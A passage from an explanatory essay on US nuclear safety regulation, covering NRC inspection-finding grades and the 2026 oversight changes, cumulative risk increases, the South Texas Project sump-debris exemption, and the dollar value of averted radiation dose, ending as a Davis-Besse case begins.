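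The grade for the same mistake depends heavily on how long the fault goes unnoticed, which may be a matter of luck. In the simple two-pump plant, CDF is 1 in 100,000. If careless maintenance disables pump B, leaving only pump A, CDF rises to 100 in 100,000. Averaged over a year, eight hours in that condition adds about 0.9 in a million (green), three days about 8 (white), ten days about 27 (yellow), and 40 days about 108 (red).

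The thresholds for white findings match those for a "small" increase in Regulatory Guide 1.174. A licensee can therefore get permission to add 3 in a million to its CDF and later receive a white finding for adding the same amount through neglect. This is reasonable because a licensee that asks first must also show that it understands the change and has kept its other protections.

An inspector can settle a green finding alone. If a finding might be more serious, a review panel makes a preliminary decision, the licensee can respond in writing or at a public conference, and the panel then decides. The licensee may appeal. More serious findings bring more inspections under a table called the Action Matrix, but even a red finding does not mean the plant has lost adequate protection. The NRC (2011) wrote in the manual that enough margin "still exists" after a red finding to prevent undue risk.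 The 2026 edition uses the more cautious "may still exist".

Many findings have no calculable effect on CDF. Emergency planning, radiation protection and security have their own grading criteria, such as whether the plant could still carry out an essential part of its emergency plan. For other findings that risk tools cannot easily handle, officials can use the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*. They may not use it merely because another method's result seems too high or too low. In that case they must keep the grade and seek an exception to the response that normally follows. This rule stops officials from switching methods to avoid a result they dislike, but still lets them act openly on their judgment.

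### The 2026 revision

Congress in 2024 and the president in 2025 told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. The commissioners approved two sets of changes in early 2026, and neither changed the thresholds between green, white, yellow and red.

Some of the changes affect the consequences of a finding. In a January memorandum, the Commission decided that white findings that licensees identify themselves would no longer count in the Action Matrix, though inspectors would still follow them up. This rewards licensees for looking for their own problems, but it also means that two plants with the same calculated increase in risk can face different levels of oversight.

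The staff also proposed to cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. It argued that the program had shrunk by only 7% since 2000 while the industry's performance had improved far more. The average number of findings above green per year had been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the preceding 15 years, although the NRC staff attributed some of the drop to new security thresholds and much of it to plant modifications that made any given failure less dangerous. These trends show that plants did well under the old level of inspection, but they are weaker evidence of how plants will do with 38% less. The staff listed among the drawbacks that inspectors could miss hidden flaws and detect declining performance later.

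The Commission approved the plan in March with amendments, listed in a memorandum from its acting secretary, Tomas Herrera. The staff had wanted to fold a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems into other work. The Commission kept the inspection but made it smaller and less frequent. It also ordered a new 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. That reduces engineering inspection from 280 hours a year before the revision to an average of about 58.

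The other major change made it harder for a problem to count as a finding. Inspectors do not record "minor" problems, the category below green, as findings or give them a color. Since May 18, 2026, a problem generally must have had some actual impact to be rated above minor. The law firm Morgan Lewis gives examples in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A fault in a safety system is minor if the system could still do its job without repairs or other special measures, and green if it could do its job only with them. Losing flood or earthquake protection equipment for more than a day but less than two weeks is also green.

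The staff wanted more consistent results, since the NRC's regional offices had for years recorded very different numbers of green findings. But requiring actual impact fits poorly with a system based on probabilities. A design error that makes a pump more likely to fail next year raises the plant's risk today, even if the pump has always worked. The licensee must still correct the error, but fewer such problems will appear in public reports, where a series of them might have pointed to a careless organization like the one that let the reactor lid corrode at Davis-Besse. One NRC official formally declined to concur with the new screening, and the agency did not publish the reasons.

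The Commission told the staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, and said it could adjust inspections again if safety performance declined significantly. Shutdowns and precursors would still reveal a large decline across the fleet, but a slow decline at one plant would be harder to see with fewer inspection hours and fewer recorded findings.

### Many small increases

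One objection to Regulatory Guide 1.174 is that a licensee could make many small changes that add up to a large one. Twenty CDF increases of 0.9 in a million would each count as very small, but together they would add 18 in a million, nearly twice the largest increase the staff would normally consider in one application.

Changes can also amplify one another. In the two-pump plant, suppose that less frequent testing raises a pump's failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. Applying this to pump A alone adds 5 in a million to CDF. Applying it to both adds 12.5 in a million, because the higher rates multiply:

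0.1 × 0.015 × 0.015 = 22.5 in a million, compared with 10 in a million at the start

This would exceed the limit of 10 in a million as a single request, but if it were split into two successive requests that added 5 and then 7.5 in a million, each would fall in the "small" region.

The guide handles this mostly through record-keeping. The PRA for a new application should already include the effects of earlier changes, so that the second request shows up as 7.5 and not another 5. The licensee lists the effects of any changes not yet in the model, along with relevant monitoring results. The staff also expects an account of the cumulative effect of past changes when a request is close to a boundary. The NRC wants evidence that a licensee uses its PRA not just "to systematically increase risk" but also to reduce it where that is worth the cost.

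This addresses the multiplication problem but does not directly limit the sum of the increases. Once an earlier increase is in the PRA, it becomes part of the baseline for the next request. The effective limit is the ceiling on total CDF, which stops further small increases at about 1 in 10,000. That ceiling is less strict for very small increases, because the licensee need not calculate total CDF unless something suggests that it is too high.

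A plant's yearly risk of core damage could therefore drift from 4 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000 without breaching the numerical guidelines. If all 95 US reactors did this, the expected rate of core damage would rise from one accident in about 260 years to one in about 105, close to the limit of one per century that Commissioner Bernthal wanted in 1986. Nothing suggests that the fleet is moving that way, and many plants have lowered their risk. But a licensee that lowers a plant's risk can later raise it again and stay within the guidelines. Only the staff's discretion prevents that, so the staff have reason to review a plant's whole history of changes even when the latest one is far from a boundary.

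## South Texas and the clogging of reactor sumps

The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant near the Gulf coast of Texas, used Regulatory Guide 1.174 for something more unusual than retiring a pump or testing a valve less often. It wanted the NRC to accept a risk calculation for a group of severe accidents in which it could not prove, by deterministic methods, that the plant's emergency cooling would work.

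### How insulation can starve the pumps

When a large pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, the type at South Texas, the escaping jet of water and steam tears insulation and paint off whatever is nearby. Emergency pumps first replace the lost coolant with water from a storage tank. Once the tank is nearly empty, they draw the spilled water from sumps in the floor of the containment building and send it back through the reactor.

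The water carries debris to the strainers over the sumps, where fibers form a mat and finer particles fill the gaps. According to the NRC's *PWR Sump Performance*, the mat can lower the pressure at the pump inlets below what the pumps need, and debris that passes through can clog valves or the fuel assemblies.

South Texas has three sets of pumps, each with its own sump, but debris is a common cause of failure that could disable them all. The pipe break that makes emergency cooling necessary also supplies debris to every sump, and the sprays that cool the containment draw on the same water.

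NRC staff had worried about debris since the 1970s. In 1996, after debris clogged strainers at several boiling water reactors, the agency opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to cover pressurized water reactors, the other US type. In 2004 it asked the owners of pressurized water reactors to evaluate the problem and make any changes they needed. The issue was still open in September 2010, when the Union of Concerned Scientists briefed the commissioners on it and noted on its title slide that 5,132 days had passed.

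### Why deterministic proof was out of reach

The emergency cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, requires a licensee to calculate how its cooling system would perform for a range of pipe breaks, including the most severe. The NRC interprets the rule as covering the effects of debris. In a typical demonstration, engineers choose the two or three breaks that would create the most debris or the worst mixture, put a scaled amount of that debris in a test tank, and show that the strainer still passes enough water.

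South Texas was a hard case because fiberglass covers nearly all of its insulated pipes and equipment. In 2006 and 2007 the operator replaced its strainers, increasing the surface area of each from about 155 square feet to about 1,800. The new strainers failed their first test but passed a second, in July 2008, that used roughly a quarter as much fiber.

The success did not last, according to a 2018 paper by three members of the project, Billings, Kaspar and Kee, in *Generic Safety Issue 191*. The test's designers had assumed that a break destroys fiberglass insulation within seven pipe diameters, and the accepted figure later became 17. The zone of destruction is roughly a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of that distance:

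(17 ÷ 7)³ ≈ 14

The amount of debris grows by less than that because walls block the jet and much of the space holds no insulation. Still, the test no longer covered the largest breaks.

The operator could have complied by replacing or reinforcing the insulation. According to the transcript of the NRC's *643rd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2017), its engineers told the committee that the work would expose workers to almost 88 person-rem per reactor, compared with about 20 in a normal operating cycle, and cost about $55 million. Billings and colleagues later put the total for the two reactors at 176 person-rem and $43 million.

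### The full simulation

In 2010 the Commission told the staff to consider risk-informed ways of closing the issue, and South Texas volunteered as the pilot plant. Its team at first tried to simulate the whole problem. A program called CASA Grande drew values for up to 50 uncertain quantities and followed the debris through thousands of possible accidents. It calculated the probability that the strainers or the core would clog, and the plant's PRA used the results to estimate CDF and LERF. The team then compared the real plant with a hypothetical one in which debris caused no trouble.

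The first estimate, in 2011, was that debris added about 5 in 10 million per year to the CDF. The operator applied to the NRC in 2013, and the review stalled over the physics. The pressure lost across a mat of debris depends on what the mat contains, the order in which the material arrived and how fast the water flows. The team used a formula to predict the loss, but Billings and colleagues concede that the testing needed to understand it fully was "truly vast". The team's experiments also suggested that chemicals forming in the water had little effect, but the NRC staff was reluctant to accept results that left them out.

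By late 2014 the team faced a test campaign that could have run for years. More simulation had not helped, because a simulation of 50 quantities convinces reviewers only if they accept the model behind each one.

### Risk over deterministic

The team's replacement, "risk over deterministic" or RoverD, uses a physical test wherever it can and assumes failure everywhere else:

1. The 2008 test sets a limit of 191.78 pounds of fine fiber, the debris that travels most easily, for the case in which two of the three sets of pumps are running. The strainer worked with that much fiber, along with particles and chemicals. The engineers assume that it fails with any more.
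2. CASA Grande, now following NRC-approved rules, calculates the debris from breaks of many sizes and directions at about 628 places, mostly welds. In the model, concrete walls stop the jet but pipes and equipment do not.
3. If no break at a location exceeds the limit, the location passes deterministically. This was true of 575 locations, which left 53.
4. At each of the 53, the program finds the smallest break that exceeds the limit. The engineers assume that every break at least that large damages the core, although some larger breaks that point in another direction would make less debris.
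5. The engineers estimate how often breaks of at least that size happen at each location. The sum over the 53 is the increase in CDF.

An invented example shows how the last step works. Suppose that breaks at least 13 inches across happen 4 times in a million years at a plant with 80 welds on pipes that large. The method divides the frequency equally, so each weld gets 5 in 100 million. If ten of the welds exceed the limit at 13 inches, they add:

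10 × 5 in 100 million = 5 in 10 million per reactor-year

A break that meets the strainer criteria must also leave the core coolable. For breaks in the pipes that carry cool water into the reactor, the engineers showed that the fiber reaching the fuel would stay well below 15 grams per assembly, an amount the NRC had already accepted. For breaks of up to 16 inches in the pipes that carry hot water out, they assumed that debris completely blocks the bottom of the core as soon as recirculation starts, and showed that enough water would still reach the core from above. They counted all larger breaks in the hot pipes as core damage without analyzing them.

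### The result

The smallest break that exceeded the limit was a complete rupture of a pipe 12.8 inches across, which connects the reactor's coolant system to the tank that controls its pressure. Billings and colleagues give the final increases per reactor-year, which fall far inside the "very small" regions of Regulatory Guide 1.174:

| | Increase due to debris | Top of the "very small" region | Share of that limit |
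|---|---|---|---|
| CDF | 1.5 in 10 million | 10 in 10 million | 15% |
| LERF | 3.75 in 10 billion | 1,000 in 10 billion | 0.4% |

LERF barely changes because South Texas has fan coolers that can remove heat from the containment without using the sumps. John Stetkar, a member of the advisory committee, pointed out that some plants have no such coolers. At those plants, he said, core damage with plugged sumps would almost certainly lead to a large release. If the releases were also early, the same CDF increase would add about 1.5 in 10 million to LERF, exceeding the "very small" limit.

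The larger strainers mattered even more, and the risk argument worked because the operator had already fixed most of the problem with hardware. Another member, Jose March-Leuba, estimated that with the old strainers a break of one or two inches would have been enough to exceed the limit. Stetkar estimated that if every two-inch break led to core damage, CDF would rise by a couple in 100,000, an increase the staff would not normally consider.

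The result also bears on whether the insulation work would have protected anyone. Over an assumed 30 more years, the two reactors together have about a 9 in a million chance of core damage caused by debris. Removing all of that risk would cost workers 176 person-rem, so the work would reduce the total expected dose only if such an accident exposed people to more than:

176 ÷ 0.000009 ≈ 20 million person-rem

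The fan coolers would probably keep the containment intact, so the public dose would probably be far smaller. By these figures, the deterministic remedy would have caused more radiation harm than it prevented, though the comparison leaves out contaminated land and depends on the accuracy of the CDF estimate.

### What the NRC approved

On July 11, 2017, the NRC amended both licenses and granted four exemptions, which it explained in *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017). One exemption was from the part of 10 CFR 50.46 that requires the deterministic calculation. The others were from general design criteria 35, 38 and 41, which cover emergency core cooling, removal of heat from the containment, and cleanup of its atmosphere. The exemptions apply only to breaks that would produce more debris than the tested limit and to hot-pipe breaks larger than 16 inches.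 For every other break, the operator must still show by deterministic analysis that the cooling works.

An exemption requires "special circumstances". The NRC found them because the deterministic method was not necessary to achieve the rules' underlying purpose of protecting the public after a pipe break. It also had to find that the exemptions posed no undue risk, which is in effect the adequate-protection standard. It based that finding on consistency with Regulatory Guide 1.174 and with the Commission's policies on safety goals and PRA. The safety goals helped support a finding under the legal standard, a role close to the indirect one the advisory committee had proposed in 1989.

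The operator's case for defense in depth rested largely on the fan coolers. It required realistic assumptions because the plant's formal design calculations relied on the coolers working together with the sprays and core cooling, which debris could disable. The operator also had to maintain its defenses against debris, so its staff inspect the containment before each restart and account for everything that people later carry in or out. If they find more debris than the analysis allows, they must act at once and restore the system within 90 days. The operator must also update the risk analysis every 48 months and tell the NRC if the result exceeds the guidelines.

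Most of the safety margin came from pessimistic assumptions in the analysis. The test included chemicals from 30 days of containment spray and an especially troublesome insulation, Marinite, that the operator later removed. But by later estimates it had too few paint particles, and the engineers had to argue that the extra insulation made up for the missing ones.

The staff left open one question, whether debris at the core inlet might make boric acid more likely to crystallize and obstruct the core. Operators add boric acid to the coolant, and it can crystallize if it becomes too concentrated. A reviewer told the advisory committee that the staff would not say whether the plant's position was good or bad, and expected the operator to return with an analysis.

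Several committee members seemed satisfied with the approach. March-Leuba said a critical break size of 13 or 14 inches, based on conservative assumptions, made him "very comfortable". Michael Corradini, who led the discussion, found the hybrid method interesting but thought its use elsewhere would depend on each plant's equipment and layout. According to an NRC list of its correspondence, the committee sent its letter on the application on May 18, 2017, about eight weeks before the approval.

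### Frequencies nobody has observed

The calculation depends on how often large pipes break, and hardly any data exist. An NRC reviewer gave 5 in a million per year as an example of a large-break frequency for this type of reactor. At that rate, a break would occur on average once every 200,000 reactor-years, ten times the combined operating record of the world's power reactors. The South Texas team took its frequencies from NUREG-1829, an NRC report that pools the judgments of an expert panel. The team had looked for a method based on the physics of cracking metal but found too little information to use one.

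The combined estimate depends on how the experts' judgments are averaged. If one expert says 1 in 10 million and another says 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean is 1 in a million but the arithmetic mean is about 5 in a million. The advisory committee had recommended several times that applicants show both, and South Texas did. The panel's figures also cover a whole plant, so the team had to divide them among the welds. It treated all welds alike, although some researchers would multiply the frequency by ten for welds that join different metals and divide it by ten for recently reinforced ones. The experts also did not settle whether a six-inch hole in a large pipe is as likely as the complete rupture of a six-inch pipe, so the team calculated the result with and without partial breaks.

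The staff answered these doubts with its own, cruder calculation. It assumed that every break of 12.8 inches or more damages the core, wherever it happens, so the division among large welds did not matter. A contractor also ran a check that assumed any break of two inches or more damages the core when only one set of pumps is available. Both results were higher than the operator's but well within the guidelines, according to the NRC transcript.

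These checks all use the same experts, so if the panel as a whole was too optimistic, every result is too low. The best protection is the size of the margin. The frequencies would have to be nearly seven times higher to move the CDF increase out of the "very small" region, and about 67 times higher to move it above the largest increase the staff normally considers. For events this rare, a sevenfold error is easy to imagine, while a 67-fold error is harder to believe but can't be ruled out from experience. Peter Riccardella, a committee member who had worked on NUREG-1829, mentioned a newer research program on pipe rupture that might give better figures, and Stetkar remarked that "the numbers will be different".

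A mistake in the strainer test would also matter because the method assigns no debris risk to breaks below the limit, and smaller breaks are more frequent. But the amount of debris falls steeply as breaks get smaller. By the same cube rule, a six-inch break destroys insulation in about a tenth of the volume that a 12.8-inch break does. The tested limit would have to be too high by roughly a factor of ten before six-inch breaks produced too much debris.

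### Replacing a rule the plant could not meet

March-Leuba asked why the NRC was treating the application as a change, since the reactor would be the same before and after approval. Lisa Regner, the NRC's project manager, agreed that "nothing has changed but the paperwork". The risk increase was measured against a hypothetical clean plant.

A critic could object that the NRC rewarded noncompliance, because the operator could not show that it met a safety rule, spent years looking for another argument, and received an exemption. If any licensee can do this when a deterministic requirement becomes expensive to meet, the requirement offers little protection against errors in the PRA.

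The NRC answered that the rule's purpose still held and that the exemptions were narrow. The history partly supports this. The operator had enlarged its strainers more than tenfold, removed the Marinite and strengthened vulnerable welds, and the staff rejected the first risk argument because it relied on models that nobody could check. The review was also demanding, with more than 40 public meetings, 13 audits and about 400 formal questions. But the objection is right that the public gave up the requirement for the plant to demonstrate that it can keep the core from melting after the largest breaks. Protection against those breaks now depends on the pipes not breaking and on the containment holding if they do.

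### Successors and the 2026 proposals

By May 2017, 18 plants had closed the issue with existing deterministic methods, 28 reactors planned to use refined ones, and about ten plants meant to follow South Texas. Vogtle in Georgia, whose operator had joined the South Texas team, had already applied. The South Texas operator claimed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) that any plant in the country could use the method, since most already had strainer tests and the break frequencies were public. The arithmetic would work at any plant, but one with smaller strainers or no fan coolers could get a much worse result. The NRC's *Assessment of Debris Accumulation on PWR Sump Performance* records that the head of the agency's reactor office closed the generic issue with a memorandum in July 2019.

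The NRC staff had also tried to make such exemptions unnecessary. In 2012 it proposed changing 10 CFR 50.46 so that licensees could use risk information to address debris, and in March 2016 it sent the commissioners a final version. The commissioners had not voted on it when the advisory committee met in May 2017.

The licensing overhaul proposed in 2026 would take a broader route. According to the summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a new section, 10 CFR 50.220, would let licensees propose risk-informed or performance-based criteria as alternatives to existing prescriptive requirements. Licensees could also depart from the general design criteria without an exemption, so a plant like South Texas would no longer need three of its four exemptions. The summary does not list a change to the cooling criteria in 10 CFR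 50.46, but the plant might be able to use the new section in place of the remaining exemption. The NRC would also no longer have to find special circumstances for departures from the design criteria, as it did for South Texas when it explained why the plant could serve the purpose of those rules without following them.

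## The dollar value of averted radiation dose

At South Texas, the dose to workers who would replace insulation could be compared directly with the dose to the public from an accident, because both were measured in person-rem. Most safety improvements cost money instead, so the NRC needs a dollar value for a person-rem to judge whether an improvement is worth its cost.

The dollar value of averted dose matters only for improvements beyond adequate protection, which must pass the Backfit Rule's tests of safety and cost. When a proposal would apply to a whole class of plants, the NRC staff first tests it against the safety goals and then compares its costs and benefits.

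### The safety-goal screen and the cost-benefit test

The procedure comes from the *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC staff sent the commissioners a final draft of the fifth revision with *SECY-18-0042* (2018), and the commissioners were still considering it in early 2022.

At the first stage, the staff asks whether the plants are already so safe that the NRC should demand nothing more, even if an improvement would be worth its cost. Analysts estimate how much the proposal would lower the affected plants' average core damage frequency, and the chance that core damage would lead to an early containment failure or to a release that bypasses the containment.

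| Reduction in CDF per reactor-year | Chance of early failure or bypass: 0.01 to 0.1 | Chance of early failure or bypass: 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | go on to costs and benefits | go on, with priority |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | managers decide | go on to costs and benefits |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | no action | managers decide |

The right-hand column is more lenient because preventing core damage does more good where the containment is likely to fail. An office director can let a proposal continue despite a "no action" result if the engineering or qualitative case for it is strong. Once a proposal passes, the staff may presume that it offers the substantial increase in safety that the Backfit Rule requires.

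Because the thresholds are absolute, plants with a very low calculated CDF are almost exempt from new requirements. The guidelines list one boiling water reactor with a CDF of 2.9 in a million from internal causes. In license renewal studies, total CDF averaged 3.2 times the CDF from internal causes, which would give this plant a total of about 9 in a million. Even a measure that eliminated every core-damage accident there would reduce CDF by less than the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The near-exemption follows from the idea that some plants are safe enough, but it also applies to a plant whose calculated CDF is low only because analysts overlooked a hazard.

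The table also does not cover measures that work only after core damage, since they do not change the core damage frequency (CDF). The staff assesses these measures case by case and expected the omission to have little practical effect. Filtered containment vents, which were disputed after Fukushima, are one example.

At the second stage, analysts add up the benefits in dollars, including averted radiation doses and property damage, and subtract the costs to the industry and the NRC. If the result is not positive, work stops unless there is a qualitative reason to continue. If several options pass, the staff looks for the largest net benefit rather than the highest benefit-cost ratio. An option that costs $1 million and yields $3 million in benefits is better than one that costs $100,000 and yields $500,000, although the second has the higher ratio.

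Proposals to relax a rule face an easier test. The staff must show that adequate protection would remain and that the savings justify the change, but the proposal does not have to pass a safety-goal screen. A new requirement can therefore fail because it would reduce risk too little, while a voluntary relaxation that would raise risk by more faces no equivalent threshold.

### From $1,000 to $5,200

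The NRC gives the history of the dollar value in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (NUREG-1530, Revision 1, 2022). The question of what dollar value to use arose in 1974, at a hearing on routine releases from reactors. Studies in the hearing record valued a person-rem at between $10 and $980. The Commission found no consensus and noted that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values" as well as actuarial ones. In 1975 it adopted $1,000 as an interim measure, slightly more than the highest published estimate.

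The interim value lasted 20 years. In 1977 the staff extended it to accidents. When the Commission asked for comments on the figure during the safety-goal trial, some people thought it was too high and suggested values as low as $100. Others thought it was too low but named no alternative. In 1985 the staff changed the figure's meaning, deciding that $1,000 per person-rem would stand for all losses outside the plant, including property and health. The Commission left the figure out of its 1986 policy statement.

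In 1995 the NRC replaced it with $2,000, limited the new value to health effects, and began discounting future benefits. Analysts now had to estimate property damage separately. The agency also derived the value from a formula for the first time:

dollars per person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of fatal cancer per rem

The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Economists often estimate it from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for $900 more in pay. Among 10,000 such workers, employers pay an extra $9 million and one more worker dies on average, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person, and the NRC does not apply its figure to doses high enough to kill someone quickly. Wage studies also have known biases.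 For example, calm and alert workers may take dangerous jobs and earn more partly because they are more productive, which inflates the estimated payment for risk.

| | 1995 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $3 million | $9.0 million |
| Cancer risk per rem | 7.3 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| Product | $2,190 | $5,220 |
| Value adopted per person-rem | $2,000 | $5,200 |

The $9.0 million is the average of the values used by the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 2014 dollars. The older risk figure included an allowance for nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects, but the newer one, from the EPA, covers only cancer deaths. The staff planned a separate method for nonfatal cancers. Because the $5,200 leaves them out, it somewhat understates the total harm from radiation.

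Most of the increase since 1975 is inflation, because consumer prices more than quadrupled between then and 2014. The 1995 value had no provision for inflation. The 2022 revision has a formula for updating the value each year with prices and earnings, to avoid another long gap between updates. In the NRC's example, $5,200 in 2014 becomes $5,300 in 2016. The underlying value had not changed by July 2026, when the NRC's proposals on radiation protection still used $5,200 in 2014 dollars as an example, according to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). One regulation, on equipment for treating routine radioactive waste from reactors, still uses the original $1,000 because the NRC has never amended it.

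Analysts repeat their calculations with $2,600 and $7,800 per person-rem to see whether the answer changes. That range covers plausible errors in either the value of a statistical life or the cancer risk, but not in both together. The NRC cites Department of Transportation guidance that puts the value of a statistical life between $5.3 million and $13.2 million, and the EPA's 90% confidence interval for the cancer risk is 2.8 to 10 in 10,000 per rem. Multiplying the two low values gives about $1,500 per person-rem, and multiplying the two high ones gives about $13,000.

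### A worked example

Suppose that a change to a plant would make a severe release less frequent by 1 in 100,000 per year, and that the release would expose the public to a million person-rem in total:

1 in 100,000 × 1,000,000 person-rem = 10 person-rem averted per year

10 person-rem × $5,200 = $52,000 per year

If the plant runs for another 20 years, the benefit is $1.04 million before discounting.

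Discounting reduces that sum because a dollar of benefit next year counts for less than a dollar today. The NRC's template for presenting results uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. If each year's benefit arrives at the end of the year, the 20 years of benefits are worth about $774,000 today at 3% and $551,000 at 7%.

The staff usually counts doses only out to 50 miles. If 40% of the dose in this example fell on people farther away, the counted benefit would drop to 6 person-rem, or $31,200, per year. Averted property damage adds to the benefit. If the release would also cause $10 billion of damage within 50 miles, reducing its annual frequency by 1 in 100,000 would be worth another $100,000 per year, about three times the counted health benefit.

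| What the analyst counts | Per year | 20 years, undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doses | $52,000 | $1.04 million | $0.77 million | $0.55 million |
| Doses within 50 miles | $31,200 | $0.62 million | $0.46 million | $0.33 million |
| Doses and property within 50 miles | $131,200 | $2.62 million | $1.95 million | $1.39 million |

A $1 million upgrade would narrowly pass on the undiscounted value of all doses, fail after discounting, and pass again with property included. A full analysis would also count doses to workers and damage to the plant, which could be large.

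Whether the upgrade reaches this stage depends on whether it prevents core damage or only strengthens the containment. If it prevents core damage, it lowers CDF by at least 1 in 100,000, because it prevents that many releases and each begins with core damage. The proposal would then pass the screen or go to managers for a decision. If the upgrade only strengthens the containment, the benefit in dollars is the same, but the table cannot be used.

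### Small doses and the linear model

A fixed price treats every person-rem alike. One rem to each of a million people and a tenth of a rem to each of ten million people both add up to a million person-rem. At a cancer death risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, both imply 580 deaths. In the second case, each person's added risk is about 6 in 100,000, and the deaths would be undetectable because they would be spread over many years in a population that loses about 20,000 people to cancer every year.

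Critics of such sums doubt that the deaths would happen. Defenders usually reply that a harm can be real even if no study could detect it. If risk is proportional to dose, spreading the same total dose over ten times as many people cuts each person's risk to a tenth and leaves the number of deaths unchanged.

That reply depends on the linear no-threshold model, under which the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. The evidence comes mainly from higher doses. Below a few hundred millirem (thousandths of a rem), it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Some opponents of the model believe that doses below a threshold are safe, and others believe that low doses are beneficial. If there were a threshold at 200 millirem, preventing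 the release would have no benefit in the case of the ten million people, but it would still have some in the case of the one million. The EPA's coefficient already makes some allowance for the uncertainty by dividing the risk per rem by 1.5 at low doses and dose rates.

The NRC has kept the linear model through two recent challenges. In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), it denied three petitions against the model. An executive order in May 2025 then directed the agency to reconsider it. In the rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC concluded that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, and that the linear model remained the most appropriate available. Keeping the model preserves the scientific basis for assigning a dollar value to small doses.

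The same proposal would end the requirement that licensees keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", meaning below the legal limits where that is practical. Instead, licensees would take progressively stronger measures as doses approached the limits. Kriha and colleagues report that a licensee could skip the analysis of projected public doses below 25 millirem per year, a quarter of the standard limit. At or above that level, it could use a cost-benefit test with the NUREG-1530 assumptions.

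The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accused the agency of weakening protection while confirming the science behind it. The NRC can keep the linear model without requiring every possible dose reduction, because some reductions cost more than they are worth. But a cut-off based on individual dose does not account for how many people receive it. At $5,200 per person-rem, averting 24 millirem is worth about $125 per person. If 10,000 people received that dose, averting it would be worth about $1.25 million a year. That would justify substantial spending, but under the cut-off nobody would have to consider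 it.

The 50-mile limit is an even cruder way to handle small doses because it selects people by distance rather than dose. An analyst counts a millirem received 49 miles from the plant but not a rem received at 51 miles.

### Discounting future deaths

At a 7% discount rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as preventing one today, and preventing a death 50 years from now counts for about 3% as much. At a 3% discount rate, the figures are 55% and 23%. Critics argue that a death is just as bad if it happens later, so discounting appears to treat future people as less important.

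The main defense of discounting lives is that the money has other uses. A dollar invested at 3% grows to $1.81 in 20 years and could then pay for more safety. If analysts discounted costs but not lives, almost any program would also look better when postponed, because each year of delay would reduce its discounted cost but not its benefit.

This is a good reason to discount, but it does not determine the rate, and it assumes that someone will set the money aside. There is also a reason to let the value of safety rise over time, since people pay more to reduce risk as they grow richer. The NRC's annual update includes earnings for this reason. A calculation that holds $5,200 fixed for 20 years while discounting it leaves out that growth.

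Discounting affects the value of averted dose as much as the price per person-rem does. Before 1995, averting 10 person-rem a year for 20 years was worth $200,000, at $1,000 per person-rem with no discounting. The price then doubled to $2,000, but with discounting at 7% the total rose only to about $212,000. Analysts could now add property damage to that total.

### Low probabilities and very large losses

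In the worked example, preventing a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a release causing a million person-rem is worth as much as preventing a routine dose of 10 person-rem that is certain to occur every year. Over 20 years, the routine dose would cause about 0.12 expected deaths, which nobody would notice. The release, if it happened, would cause 580 and might also empty towns and end public support for nuclear power. Many people would pay more to prevent the release than the routine dose.

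Part of the difference comes from harms that person-rem do not measure, some of which analysts can add separately, as they do with property. In 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards went further and proposed allowing spending of up to twice the expected economic loss. According to the NRC history, the committee wanted to account for losses that nobody could quantify and to favor preventing damage over repairing it.

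The rest may be a dislike of catastrophe itself, which the committee's extra weight for large accidents would have reflected. But a regulator with a limited budget who applied that weight would accept up to four scattered deaths to prevent one death in an accident that kills 1,000, which is hard to justify to the people who would die. The case for extra weight is stronger for losses that get worse when they happen together. A thousand families who each lose a home in a different town can stay near their jobs, schools and relatives, which they couldn't do if they all lived in one town that was abandoned.

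Any error in the PRA's frequencies also carries through to the dollar benefit, and the final figure does not show which input is weak. The NRC relies more on other considerations when the result is close, for instance when costs and benefits are within a factor of five of each other. For the example with property included and a 7% discount rate, that covers any upgrade costing between about $280,000 and $7 million. Officials would have to decide on such an upgrade largely on other grounds, such as defense in depth and how far they trust the estimated frequency.

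## Three decisions in which calculation and judgment disagreed

Under NRC guidance, officials should weigh calculated risks and costs together with other factors, but the guidance does not specify which should prevail when they conflict. Officials had to choose in three disputes between 2001 and 2015. One concerned whether a reactor was safe to keep running, and the other two concerned safety improvements that might not have been worth their cost.

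### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

At Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor in Ohio, metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In the spring of 2001, the owner of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of its nozzles. Pressure in the vessel could eject a nozzle cracked in this way, leaving a hole through which coolant would escape. In August the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

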